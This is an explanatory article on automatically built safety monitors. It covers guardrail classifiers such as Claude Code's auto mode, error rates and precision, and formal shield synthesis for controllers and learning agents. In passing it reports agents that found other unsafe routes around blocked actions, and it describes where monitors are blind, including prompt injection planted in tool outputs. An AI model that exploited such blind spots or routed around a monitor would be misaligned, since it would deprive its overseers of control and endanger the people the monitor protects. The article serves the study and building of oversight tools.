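# Automatically Built Safety Monitors: Whether They Scale and What They Guarantee

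## What a safety monitor does and what building one automatically means

A safety monitor is a component that watches an AI system or another machine from outside and blocks, corrects or reports behavior that breaks a rule. The system it watches, called the guarded system, can be a chatbot, a software agent that runs commands and issues refunds, or a traffic-light controller. Engineers who work with language models mostly call a safety monitor a "guardrail".

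Programmers have traditionally written monitors by hand. Now an algorithm can also compute one from rules in formal logic, a language model can write one as program code, or a training run can produce one from examples. How far these methods can replace hand-building depends on which parts of the work they take over and how much anyone can know about the resulting monitor's mistakes.

### What a monitor receives and what it can do

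Monitors work from partial information. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes three steps that reduce the information before it reaches the monitor. An adapter turns the guarded system's activity into events, such as a request to use a tool. A projection keeps only some fields of each event, and an abstraction translates those fields into the monitor's vocabulary, which for a monitor built on logic may be a row of true-or-false values. For a history τ of the guarded system, obs(τ) is what reaches the monitor and b(τ) is the correct verdict. Ferrando proves that an exact monitor exists if and only if obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′) for any two histories τ and τ′. If two histories look the same to the monitor but require different verdicts, it must give both the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them.

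A deployed example is the classifier behind "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It is a language model that checks risky actions before they run, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains what it receives: the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, nothing else. Anthropic removed the agent's own prose so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removed tool outputs because attackers plant instructions there. The cost is exactly the kind Ferrando describes. When the agent names a job that the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. (Restoring the missing text would not obviously help. It lowered the classifier's performance on Anthropic's test of overeager actions, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites a similar finding that monitors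 often do better when shown less.)

The mildest monitors only report. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a system that reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its end, grades the severity and alerts staff. This helps investigators, but only after the action has happened. To block an action, a monitor needs a point where it can hold the action until it reaches a verdict. Auto mode does this and tells the agent the reason for a denial so that the agent can try something else. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, a human takes over. *Safety Sentry* (2026) adds asking a human as a third possible verdict, alongside execute and refuse. A correcting monitor goes further by replacing an unsafe output with a safe one. Shields, which algorithms usually compute from logical rules, work this way.

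These powers limit which rules a monitor can enforce. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) recounts a result of the computer scientist Fred Schneider that a monitor that can only halt the system can enforce only safety properties. A safety property says that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up after finitely many steps, and the monitor can halt the system just before that step. Such a monitor can't enforce "every request eventually gets an answer", because no finite wait proves a violation and halting the system doesn't produce the answer. Monitors that can also insert and suppress actions can enforce some rules of this kind.

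Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment with customer-transaction agents in which the monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. In contrast, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) found that task completion held steady or improved on three benchmarks when simple rule checks were used, possibly because a clear refusal told the agent what to fix. The effect of a block seems to depend a good deal on what the agent does next.

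Training changes the guarded system's own tendencies, while a monitor leaves the system as it is. Training does help. In one comparison by Hong and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o with the later GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a requirement from 52% to 20%, but 20% is still high for an airline or a hospital. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents one such external checker, argues that it can catch mistakes the trained agent still makes, without retraining the agent.

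### Four jobs, and who does them

Hong and colleagues give the example of a rule that refunds above $50 require approval. Turning this rule into a working monitor involves four tasks.

- **Stating the rule.** Does store credit count as a refund? Do two refunds of $30 on one order? Whose approval counts? The answers make up the specification, the statement of what the guarded system must not do.
- **Producing the mechanism.** Something has to compare the amount with the limit, look for the approval and reach a verdict.
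- **Connecting it to real inputs.** The mechanism must receive every refund request, with the true amount, before the money moves. A monitor checks only the actions that cross the point where someone installed it, and Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, found that the position with the widest view of an agent's actions carries the least information about what they mean.
- **Checking the result.** Someone has to find out whether the finished monitor stops what it should stop and leaves the rest alone.

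In hand-building, people do all four. Each automatic method takes over some of them, and the rest stay where they were.

The oldest family of methods computes the monitor from a specification written in logic. In 1962, Alonzo Church posed the underlying problem of constructing a machine that satisfies such a specification whatever inputs it receives. Computer scientists call this reactive synthesis. The algorithm produces the monitor and does much of the checking, since its output satisfies the specification by construction. People still have to write the specification and connect the inputs.

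In the second family, a language model translates a policy from ordinary language into code or formal rules that serve as the monitor. This automates building the mechanism and also part of stating the rule, since the translation determines, for example, which database field means "approved". Automating that step is risky. On one benchmark in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations into a formal planning language kept the meaning of the original. (The survey's main search closed in May 2026 and this is a single benchmark, so current models may well do better.) The code may run the same way every time and still enforce the wrong rule, so there is more to check.

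The third family learns the monitor from data. Developers collect examples of harmful and harmless behavior, or a signal that scores outcomes, and train a network until its verdicts fit. When another model generates the examples from a written list of rules, as with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, people state the rule only by writing that list. Developers have to check the monitor by testing it, because nobody writes its decision procedure or can simply read it after training.

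Some monitors fit more than one family. In auto mode, people wrote the rules in English and a general-purpose language model applies them to each action, so the rules are hand-made but the mechanism is learned. Hand-building is also a stronger alternative than it may seem. Hong and colleagues examined the policies of three benchmarks, for customer service, in-car assistants and medical records, and judged that ordinary program checks could enforce 93 of 126 requirements. All but five of those 93 needed only simple checks, such as comparing the name on a ticket with the name of the user. This result covers agents with a narrow task and a short list of tools. For general-purpose agents, they found no benchmark that stated its rules precisely enough across tasks to allow the same analysis.

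### Four meanings of "scale"

Whether a way of building monitors scales is really four questions, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

One demand on safety monitors is to enforce more rules. When Hong and colleagues ran an automated hazard analysis for the medical-records assistant, it produced 5,138 candidate requirements, and they sampled 4% of them to keep the work manageable. Thousands of rules also overlap and contradict one another, so the work can grow faster than the number of rules.

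A monitoring method may also need to scale to more complex guarded systems. For methods that reason about every situation, each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of situations, so 30 variables give more than a billion. For learned monitors, the difficulty is that a more complex system can present more situations unlike those in their training data. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) lowered the share of an agent's tool calls that used tools known from training. When that share fell below about half, the ranking of their detectors reversed. Randomly hiding tool names during training removed most of the effect.

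Handling more traffic depends on the cost of each check, and this is where automation has its clearest advantage over people. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and put one clearly dangerous command into each session's approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is a company's study of its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own code, so it may understate what a careful owner would catch, but these limitations less easily explain the decline over a session.

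Computation also costs money, so developers screen in stages. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, pass every exchange through a cheap classifier and send only the suspicious ones, about 10% in one version, to an expensive one. Together with other optimizations, this cut the computing cost by a factor of 5.4, and a later design cut it by a factor of 40. *Exstill* (2026) cites an Anthropic estimate that the overhead is roughly 1% of compute on one model's traffic. However, harmful exchanges that the cheap classifier lets through never reach the expensive one.

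The last demand is for rules that are faster to change. An organization that uses auto mode can edit the list of blocked actions as text. A programmer can change $50 to $100 in a hand-coded check in a minute. A synthesis tool has to run again on the new formula, and a trained classifier may need new examples, retraining and more tests before it reflects the change.

### Error rates and rare harms

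A monitor can be wrong in two ways. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks or flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test for monitors built on language models, measures both because either is easy to reduce to zero alone. For example, a monitor that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, but it also blocks every harmless case. A third measure, precision, is the share of blocked or flagged cases that are actually harmful.

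Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. (The false-positive rate is realistic: Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, nearly all of which is presumably harmless.)

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 5,000 | about 5,095 |
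| Let through | 5 | about 9,994,900 | about 9,994,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 95 divided by 5,095, or 1.9%. More than 98 alarms in 100 are false, although the monitor makes few mistakes by either of the other measures. In general, if π is the share of cases that are harmful,

precision = π × (1 − miss rate) / [π × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − π) × false-positive rate].

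With π at one in 100,000, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Eliminating all misses would raise precision only to 2.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value would raise it to 16%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer networks and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector.

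How much low precision matters depends on what the monitor does with an alarm. If it blocks the flagged exchange, one harmless exchange in 2,000 gets a refusal, which many operators would accept. If it reports the exchange to analysts, they read about 54 alarms for every real one.

A monitor's precision also depends on how common harmful exchanges are. If 10,000 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful instead of 100, the same monitor's precision would rise to 66%. Published tests tend to overstate precision because they contain a larger share of harmful cases than a monitor would see in use. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. One of their own detectors scored 0.879 on a common measure of ranking quality, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet at an attack rate of 2% it raised 12.2 false alerts for each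 true one. *StepShield* (2026) compares two monitors on a test set where 8.1% of cases were bad. A guard that matched fixed patterns caught 86% of the bad cases but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones, so its precision was 9%. A language-model judge flagged only 5.6% of the harmless cases and had a precision of 60%. If one case in 100,000 were harmful, the judge would raise about 5,900 false alarms for each true one.

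### Measured rates and proofs

A monitor's measured error rate depends on the sample of cases used to test it. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% for auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. It had only 52 real overeager actions for measuring the miss rate, because an agent first has to attempt something dangerous and someone has to notice. The classifier missed 17% of them, and with so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The miss rate was 5.7% on synthetic attempts to leak data, 11% on the commands shown to the paid testers, and 7% on attacks that the safety company Apollo Research devised, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier against an earlier batch. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the rate on real traffic. The classifier changed between some of these tests, but much of the spread probably comes from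 differences between the cases.

A proof covers every run of a stated model of the system. Ferrando gives such a proof for a gate that holds each action and then releases or blocks it. The proof assumes that every effect passes through the gate, that the gate handles one action at a time and has an accurate record of what has already happened, that it rejects every action that would break the rule, and that a rejection or a crash leaves the action blocked. At the start nothing has happened, so the rule holds. A blocked action changes nothing, and a released action has passed the check, so the rule still holds after either. By induction the rule holds at every point of every run, however rare, including runs that no tester thought of and runs that an attacker steers.

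Theorists usually want two guarantees from such a monitor. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) calls them soundness and transparency. Soundness means that everything the monitor lets through obeys the rule, and transparency means that the monitor doesn't alter runs that already obey it. In effect, the miss rate and the false-positive rate are both zero, measured against the written rule. These guarantees depend on the proof's assumptions and on how the rule is written. If the agent can also issue refunds through a tool that bypasses the gate, the proof does not apply to those refunds. Even a gate with a flawless proof will release two $30 refunds on the same order if the rule's author considered only one refund at a time.

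## A traffic-light shield computed from three rules

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, use a crossing between a highway and a farm road to show how an algorithm computes a shield, the kind of monitor that replaces unsafe outputs with safe ones. At every tick of a clock, a controller sets each road's light to red or green. One input signal tells it whether an emergency vehicle is approaching. A real controller may also coordinate with neighboring lights, read car sensors and pedestrian buttons, and adapt to the weather. That can make it too complex for a model checker, a program that proves that a design meets its specification or returns a run that breaks it. Synthesizing the whole controller from logic would require a complete specification, which can be as hard to write as the controller itself. Bloem and colleagues leave the controller alone and enforce only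 three rules:

1. The two lights are never green together.
2. When an emergency vehicle is approaching, both lights are red.
3. The green light never passes directly from one road to the other. Both lights show red in between.

The algorithm uses no information about the controller's internals, so the same shield works with any controller that has these signals, including one bought from a company that keeps its design secret.

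### From rules to an automaton

The highway's light comes first in each pair of letters, so gr means green for the highway and red for the farm road. The first two rules each apply to a single moment, so a truth table is enough to enforce them. Let p stand for the emergency signal, and h and f for a green light on the highway and the farm road. The corrected outputs are then h′ = ¬p ∧ h and f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f, which a circuit with three gates and no memory can compute.

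The third rule depends on what the lights showed a moment ago, so it needs an automaton, a machine with a few states and rules for moving between them. In state H the highway has green, in F the farm road has green, and in B both roads have red. From B, the output gr leads to H, rg leads to F and rr stays in B. From H, the legal outputs are gr, which stays in H, and rr, which leads to B. From F, they are rg, which stays in F, and rr, which leads to B. While an emergency vehicle is approaching, only rr is legal, and it leads to B from every state. Any other output leads to an error state.

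A monitor that only reports violations just has to follow such an automaton, and researchers could generate one long before shields existed. Havelund and Roşu's *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002) describes a NASA tool that turns a rule about the present and the past into monitoring code. One such rule would be "if the highway has green now, the farm road did not have green one step ago". The tool breaks the rule into its parts. Whether each part is true now depends only on the current state and the values one step earlier, so the generated code keeps two rows of true-or-false values, one for now and one for the previous step. It fills in the new row from the smallest parts up to the whole rule and prints a message if the whole rule is false. Memory use stays constant however long the program runs. In the paper's worked example, a rule with nine parts, only three values had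 to carry over from one step to the next. The paper also describes a version that runs inside the monitored program and raises an error when a rule is broken, so the program can try to recover, but the monitor doesn't work out what the program should do instead.

Correcting an output is harder because the shield has to choose a replacement. The lights have to show something at every tick, so the shield can't halt the system or wait to see what comes next.

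### The algorithm

The algorithm starts with one automaton per rule and combines them into a product, in which each state records the current state of every rule automaton. The first two traffic rules need no memory and add no states, so the product is the automaton with H, B and F.

Next, the algorithm treats the product as a safety game between two players. In each round the environment picks the input, here the emergency signal, and then the system picks an output. The system wins if the play never reaches an error state. The winning region consists of the states from which the system can win whatever the environment does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how to compute this region backwards. The computation starts with the set of error states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the play into the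 set. When there is nothing left to add, the states outside the set are the winning region.

In the traffic example, rr is legal everywhere, so H, B and F are all winning. In other games, a state can be losing even though it breaks no rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. A shield must therefore step in when the guarded system is about to leave the winning region, which may be well before the system breaks a rule.

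To keep checking the controller after an illegal output, the algorithm assumes that the controller should have produced one of the legal outputs and tracks every state those outputs would have led to. For the traffic light, this gives six possible sets of states: H, B, F, H or B, F or B, and all three. Later outputs narrow the set. The algorithm records another violation only if an output is illegal from every state in the set, a rule Bloem and colleagues describe as "innocent until proved guilty".

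A counter limits how long the shield may go on changing outputs. A violation sets the counter to k, and each later step without a violation lowers it by one. The shield may change the output at the step of the violation and for up to k − 1 steps after it. If the controller commits another violation while the counter is above 1, the shield permanently enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to stay close to the controller's outputs. With k = 1, the shield never enters this mode.

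The algorithm then builds a larger safety game. The environment now picks both the input and the controller's output, so the shield must work even with the worst possible controller. Each state of the game contains the set of possible controller states, the counter, a bit recording whether the shield has just changed an output, and the state of the rule automaton run on the shield's output. The shield loses if the lights break a rule or if it changes an output outside a recovery period. A winning strategy assigns an output to every combination of state and input, and the tool writes it out as a circuit. If there is no winning strategy for k = 1, the tool tries k = 2, and so on.

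### Both lights green in state F

Suppose the farm road has green, no emergency vehicle is near, and the controller outputs gg. From F, the legal outputs are rg and rr, so the shield must output one of them, and the algorithm continues from the set "F or B".

Showing rg keeps the lights in F. At the next tick the controller may output gr, which is not a new violation because it is legal for a controller in B. With k = 1, the recovery period is over and the shield must pass gr through. The lights would then jump from rg to gr and break the third rule, so showing rg loses the game for k = 1.

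If the shield shows rr instead, the lights are in B. Every output legal from F is also legal from B, so the shield can pass on the next output if it is legal from either state. The computed shield shows red on both roads for one tick and then stops changing the output. If the controller's next output is gr, the set of possible states shrinks to H. If the next output is rg while an emergency vehicle approaches, it is illegal from both F and B, so the algorithm records a second violation. Only rr would have been legal, so the set shrinks to B.

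### The two promises

Bloem and colleagues guarantee two properties of a shield. Correctness means that the controller and the shield together obey every rule, whatever the controller does. Minimum interference means that the shield changes an output only if it has to, and as little as possible. These correspond to soundness and transparency, which theorists require of monitors in general. Correctness alone would be easy to achieve, since a circuit that always shows red on both roads obeys all three traffic rules.

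For some rules, no finite k is enough. Suppose a controller has two outputs and must either keep the first on and the second off forever, or keep the first off forever. If it starts with both on, the shield has to choose one of the two patterns, and the controller may then follow the other. The shield would then have to correct it at every later step because of a single mistake. The basic procedure would keep raising k indefinitely, but Bloem and colleagues also give a variant that detects such cases.

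### What the tool produced

The tool computed the traffic-light shield, with k = 1, in a fraction of a second. A standard optimizer then reduced the circuit to 5 latches (one-bit memories) and 41 gates. Most of the circuit's states are unreachable or equivalent, and the rest correspond to H, B and F. The shield shows the controller's output if the rules allow it after the last lights shown, and otherwise shows red on both roads. A competent programmer could have written that by hand, probably with a smaller circuit, since three states fit into two bits. In this example, the algorithm mainly adds the guarantee that red on both roads is always the right correction.

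Bloem and colleagues tested the shield on a textbook controller to which they had added two bugs. The controller switched straight from rg to gr if the last car left the farm road at a rare moment, and it turned only the highway's light red when an emergency vehicle approached. In a run of 15 steps, the shield changed two outputs, one for each bug, and left the other 13 unchanged.

A second test used an arbiter, the component that decides which device may use a chip's shared data bus. Under one of its rules, once a locked burst of four transfers has started, no other access may start until the burst is over. The tool again built the shield in a fraction of a second, and the reduced shield had 4 latches and 77 gates. The researchers planted a counting error that made the arbiter start its next burst too early, and the shield blocked that burst. The arbiter received no signal that this had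 happened, so it behaved as if the burst were running. The arbiter and the shield were back in sync only after the blocked burst would have ended.

They then enforced larger sets of the arbiter's rules. These are five of the nine sets:

| Rules | States in the product | Outputs | Smallest k | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 7.8 s |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 65 s |
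| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 242 s |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 7 | unknown | over an hour |

Two other sets also ran for more than an hour without a result. The number of states in the product poorly predicts the running time, since one set with 12 states took a tenth of a second and another did not finish. Bloem and colleagues expect the long running times to matter little because a system usually has few critical rules, often simple ones. That seems right for a traffic light but is less obvious for something like the medical-records assistant for which Hong and colleagues generated thousands of candidate requirements.

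The last test covered ten rule patterns that engineers often use in verification. Seven of them took at most 0.34 seconds each and gave shields of at most 14 gates. The other three require something to happen eventually, which is not a safety property, so the researchers added a deadline. Computing time and shield size then varied widely. With a limit of 256 steps, one pattern took 34 seconds and gave a shield of 890 gates. For another, raising the limit from 12 to 16 steps increased the time from 5.4 to 377 seconds and the size from 2,901 to 13,140 gates.

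### Shields for systems that learn

The traffic rules involve only signals that the shield reads or sets. A rule about collisions or water levels also depends on how an action affects the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues extended shields to such rules for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Without a safeguard, the agent may have to try an unsafe action to learn that it is unsafe.

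Their method needs a second automaton besides the rules, a rough model of what the environment can do after each action. One example is a water tank that holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 liters per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 liter per second flows out. After each switch, the valve has to keep its setting for three seconds. The agent has to save energy without being told how energy use depends on the water level. The rules and the model together give a game with 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 liters, because at 94 liters, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank to 100. The 93-liter limit isn't in any of the rules. The algorithm derived it by looking ahead, which is more than it had to do for the traffic light.

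A shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after the agent and replace any unsafe action it chooses. The second arrangement also works for an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield, but an agent that is still learning needs a reward to record for the action that was replaced. A penalty can teach the agent to avoid unsafe actions but doesn't guarantee that it will. If the agent instead records the reward of the replacement, it may keep choosing unsafe actions indefinitely, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. With either reward, the shield has to stay on after training.

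Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. Synthesis took two seconds or less for the grid worlds, the car and the tank. The shielded agents broke no rules in training, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its run. In most cases the shielded agents also learned faster, but in Seaquest the shield made no difference to performance. In one grid world, only one of the shielded versions found the best route. Its agent ranked three actions by preference, the shield took the first safe one, and rejected actions carried no penalty.

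Ruling out all risk can hurt performance. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone in wind that had a 5% chance of pushing it off course at each step. A shield that allowed no risk of a crash within 20 steps sent the drone the long way around a building. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk let it fly between the buildings, and the drone learned faster and earned more reward with these shields than with the strict one or none.

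Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that a model is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can generate the model from a simulated grid world with a single command. This is possible because the grid world, unlike a street, is a program with known rules.

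### Missing rules, wrong sensors and wrong models

A shield's guarantee covers only the rules that someone wrote down. A controller that has crashed and shows red on both roads forever obeys all three traffic rules, and so does one that gives each road green for a single tick at a time. The shield leaves both controllers' outputs unchanged, as minimum interference requires. Adding the missing rule usually means computing a new shield, which takes time. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) presents a method that avoids this delay by preparing in advance for a family of possible rules, for example for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves, but someone still has to specify the family.

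If the emergency signal fails and reports that no vehicle is coming, the traffic shield will let the highway stay green in front of an ambulance. The proof remains correct because it covers only what the signal reports. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a taxiway's center line. In the simulation, a small robot stood in for the aircraft. A neural network assigns each image to one of 15 combinations of position and heading. The shield replaces this single estimate with a set of estimates that should contain the true state with a chosen probability, and allows an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. This generally lowered the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far, compared with a shield that used the single estimate. But larger sets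 more often left no permitted action. With the probability set to 95%, the aircraft completed more runs than with the single-estimate shield. At 99% and 99.5%, it completed fewer because it got stuck so often.

The 95% is itself conditional. It holds if the images used for calibration resemble those the aircraft will meet, and a shield changes which images those are, because it changes where the aircraft goes. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, get around this by estimating the network's error rates separately for each true state, with a margin of uncertainty around each rate. Suppose an action is safe in state 1 but not in state 2, and the probability of state 1 is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives a reading that occurs 70% to 90% of the time in state 1 and 20% to 40% of the time in state 2. In the worst case, the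 probability of state 1 is now

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and in the best case it is 0.87. A shield that demands at least 0.6 blocks the action, although it may well be safe. The guarantee now has two layers: with high probability the training data gave margins that contain the true error rates, and if they do, each permitted action meets the demanded level. It also assumes that the model of the aircraft's movement is exact. Fog that was absent from the training data could push the error rates outside the margins.

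The environment model can also be wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent can break a rule only after the environment has done something the model ruled out. In the game, they count any such event as a win for the shield, so the shield doesn't have to enforce the rules from then on. If water flowed into the tank at 3 liters per second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 liters could bring the level to 102 within three seconds. The traffic-light shield avoids this problem because it needs no model of the road, but it guarantees much less, since it controls only what the lights show and drivers can still ignore them.

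Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback, such as braking or landing, when a system is outside the winning region. Other researchers try to correct the model. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the assumptions about the environment explicitly, checks them while the system runs and rewrites the specification when one fails. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield uses probabilities learned from data and allows for the full range of values consistent with the data. Safety then holds with high confidence instead of certainty, and the shield becomes less restrictive as the learned model improves.

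## Synthesis when the number of states explodes

Bloem and colleagues' tool computed the traffic-light shield in a fraction of a second, but on three sets of bus-arbiter rules it ran for more than an hour without producing a shield. The general problem is called state-space explosion. Each new rule or variable can multiply the number of situations a synthesis algorithm has to consider.

### Two exponentials

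Engineers often write the rules for synthesis in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to "and", "or" and "not". An example of an LTL rule is "Always, if a request arrives, the next output is a grant". According to *Natural Synthesis* (2026), Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that synthesis from LTL is complete for doubly exponential time. This means that the running time can grow roughly like 2^(2^n) for a rule of length n, and that no algorithm avoids doubly exponential growth on every rule.

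The standard method reaches this size in two steps. It first turns the rule into an automaton whose states record which parts of the rule are still to be fulfilled. A rule with n parts has up to 2^n such combinations. This automaton can have several possible moves for the same input. For "eventually p", one move requires p now and another leaves it for later. The right move can depend on future inputs, which a controller doesn't have, so the second step builds a new automaton that tracks every state the first could be in. Its states are essentially sets of the first automaton's states, and a set of 2^n states has 2^(2^n) subsets. The synthesis game then takes place on this second automaton.

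For some rules, the finished machine needs that many states. Suppose every badge in a building has an n-bit number. Some badges are registered, then someone scans a badge, and the door must open if and only if that badge was registered. The rule is short, with about one clause per bit ("the first bits agree", "the second bits agree", and so on). But the machine needs a different state for each possible set of registered badges, because for any two different sets, some badge should open the door in one case and not in the other. With 2 bits there are 4 badges and 16 sets, with 5 bits 32 badges and about 4.3 billion sets, and with 10 bits 1,024 badges and about 1.8 × 10^308 sets.

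A circuit can store one of those sets in 1,024 one-bit memories, an ordinary number for a chip. So the machine can be easy to write down even if an algorithm that goes through its states one by one would never finish.

### The bound for shields

The shield algorithm starts from automata and so skips the translation from LTL. It has an exponential step of its own, though. After an illegal output it tracks every state the controller might have meant to reach, so it works with sets of states. Bloem and colleagues write |R| for the number of states in the product of the rule automata, which is at most the numbers for the single rules multiplied together. The game may then contain 2^|R| tracked sets, further multiplied by the counter and the other parts of the game. For rules with four states each, the numbers are:

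| Rules | States in the product | Possible tracked sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |

With m such rules there are 2^(4^m) possible sets, which is doubly exponential in the number of rules.

These figures are upper limits, and typical cases stay far below them. Rules without memory add no states, and many combinations of states never occur. In the arbiter tests, one rule alone had 3 states, and adding a second rule brought the product only to 5. The tool also stores sets of states as compact formulas instead of lists, much as the door's circuit stores a set of badges. But the limit doesn't reliably predict how long synthesis takes. The two arbiter rule sets with 12 states have the same limit of 4,096 tracked sets, yet only one finished within an hour. The other probably took longer because it had seven outputs instead of three, and each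 output doubles the number of possible replacements.

LTL synthesis is similarly uneven. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026) explain in *SemML 2.0* that the full automaton can be doubly exponential in size, but only a small part of it may matter for deciding the game. Their tool builds the automaton piece by piece and keeps checking whether the part built so far is enough. Each state is labelled with formulas that describe what remains to be satisfied, and a machine-learning model uses these labels to guess which part to build next. A bad guess slows the tool down but can't make the result wrong, because the game solver still has to find a winning strategy. They tested four tools on 1,585 problems from SYNTCOMP 2025, the annual competition for synthesis tools. All four solved 924 of the problems in under 10 seconds, but no tool solved any of another 128 within 30 minutes.

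### What the classical remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to enforce only a few critical rules, as Bloem and colleagues recommend, and leave everything else to the controller. The price is that nothing guards the other rules. Their method can recover some of this if engineers have already proved that the controller obeys certain rules. The full bound on the running time is proportional to

k² × 2^(2|R|) × |V|⁴ × |R|²,

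where |V| is the number of states in the product of the proved rules and |R| now counts only the unproved ones. A proved rule no longer adds to the exponent. For three four-state rules and k = 1, proving two of them lowers the bound from about 10^42 to about 270 million. However, engineers often want a shield precisely because they couldn't prove things about the controller. And if the controller does break a "proved" rule, the shield may output anything from then on.

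Another approach restricts the logic. In GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, a rule can relate the current values of the signals to the next ones. It can also require some things to happen again and again, provided that the environment does certain things again and again. Synthesis then takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number still doubles with every yes-or-no variable, so one of the two exponentials remains. The person writing the rules also has to do more by hand, such as adding 1,024 memory variables for the door with 10-bit badges. GR(1) can't express some requirements, for example that a machine's alarm stays off forever from some point on. That matters less for safety monitors, since GR(1) can express safety properties once the writer has added enough memory.

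Abstraction shrinks the model by leaving out details irrelevant to safety. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, this takes considerable expertise in modeling languages that many people who train agents have never learned. The paper's tool still lists every state of the reduced model, so it works only when that model is small.

Rules about numbers need abstraction even more, because there are infinitely many numbers. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an input x and an output y, both whole numbers. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. If x is 10 or more, the current y must be at most x. The method replaces the numbers with three yes-or-no statements: x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x. It then works out which combinations of answers the system can produce for each x. This sorts every x into one of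 three classes, which an ordinary synthesis tool can handle: below 9, exactly 9, and 10 or above. When x goes from 5 to 10 and the controller outputs 11, the shield replaces it with 10, the only number that satisfies both rules.

The drawback here is the work of finding the classes. Three statements have 8 combinations of answers, and each class corresponds to a set of combinations, so there are 256 candidate classes, of which only 3 exist. With five statements there would be about 4.3 billion candidates. The work of a naive search would therefore grow doubly exponentially with the number of statements, the same kind of growth that makes LTL synthesis hard.

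Designers can also split one large shield into several small ones. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, do this for agents that can't see exactly where they are. A shield for such an agent has to consider sets of possible positions, and their number is exponential in the number of positions. In one example they divide a grid with traps into four quadrants and compute a shield for each, including the cells just across its border. The agent may take an action only if all the shields allow it. These are some of their results:

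| Task | One shield | Several shields |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps, side 6 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Maze with traps, side 10 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Maze with traps, side 16 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
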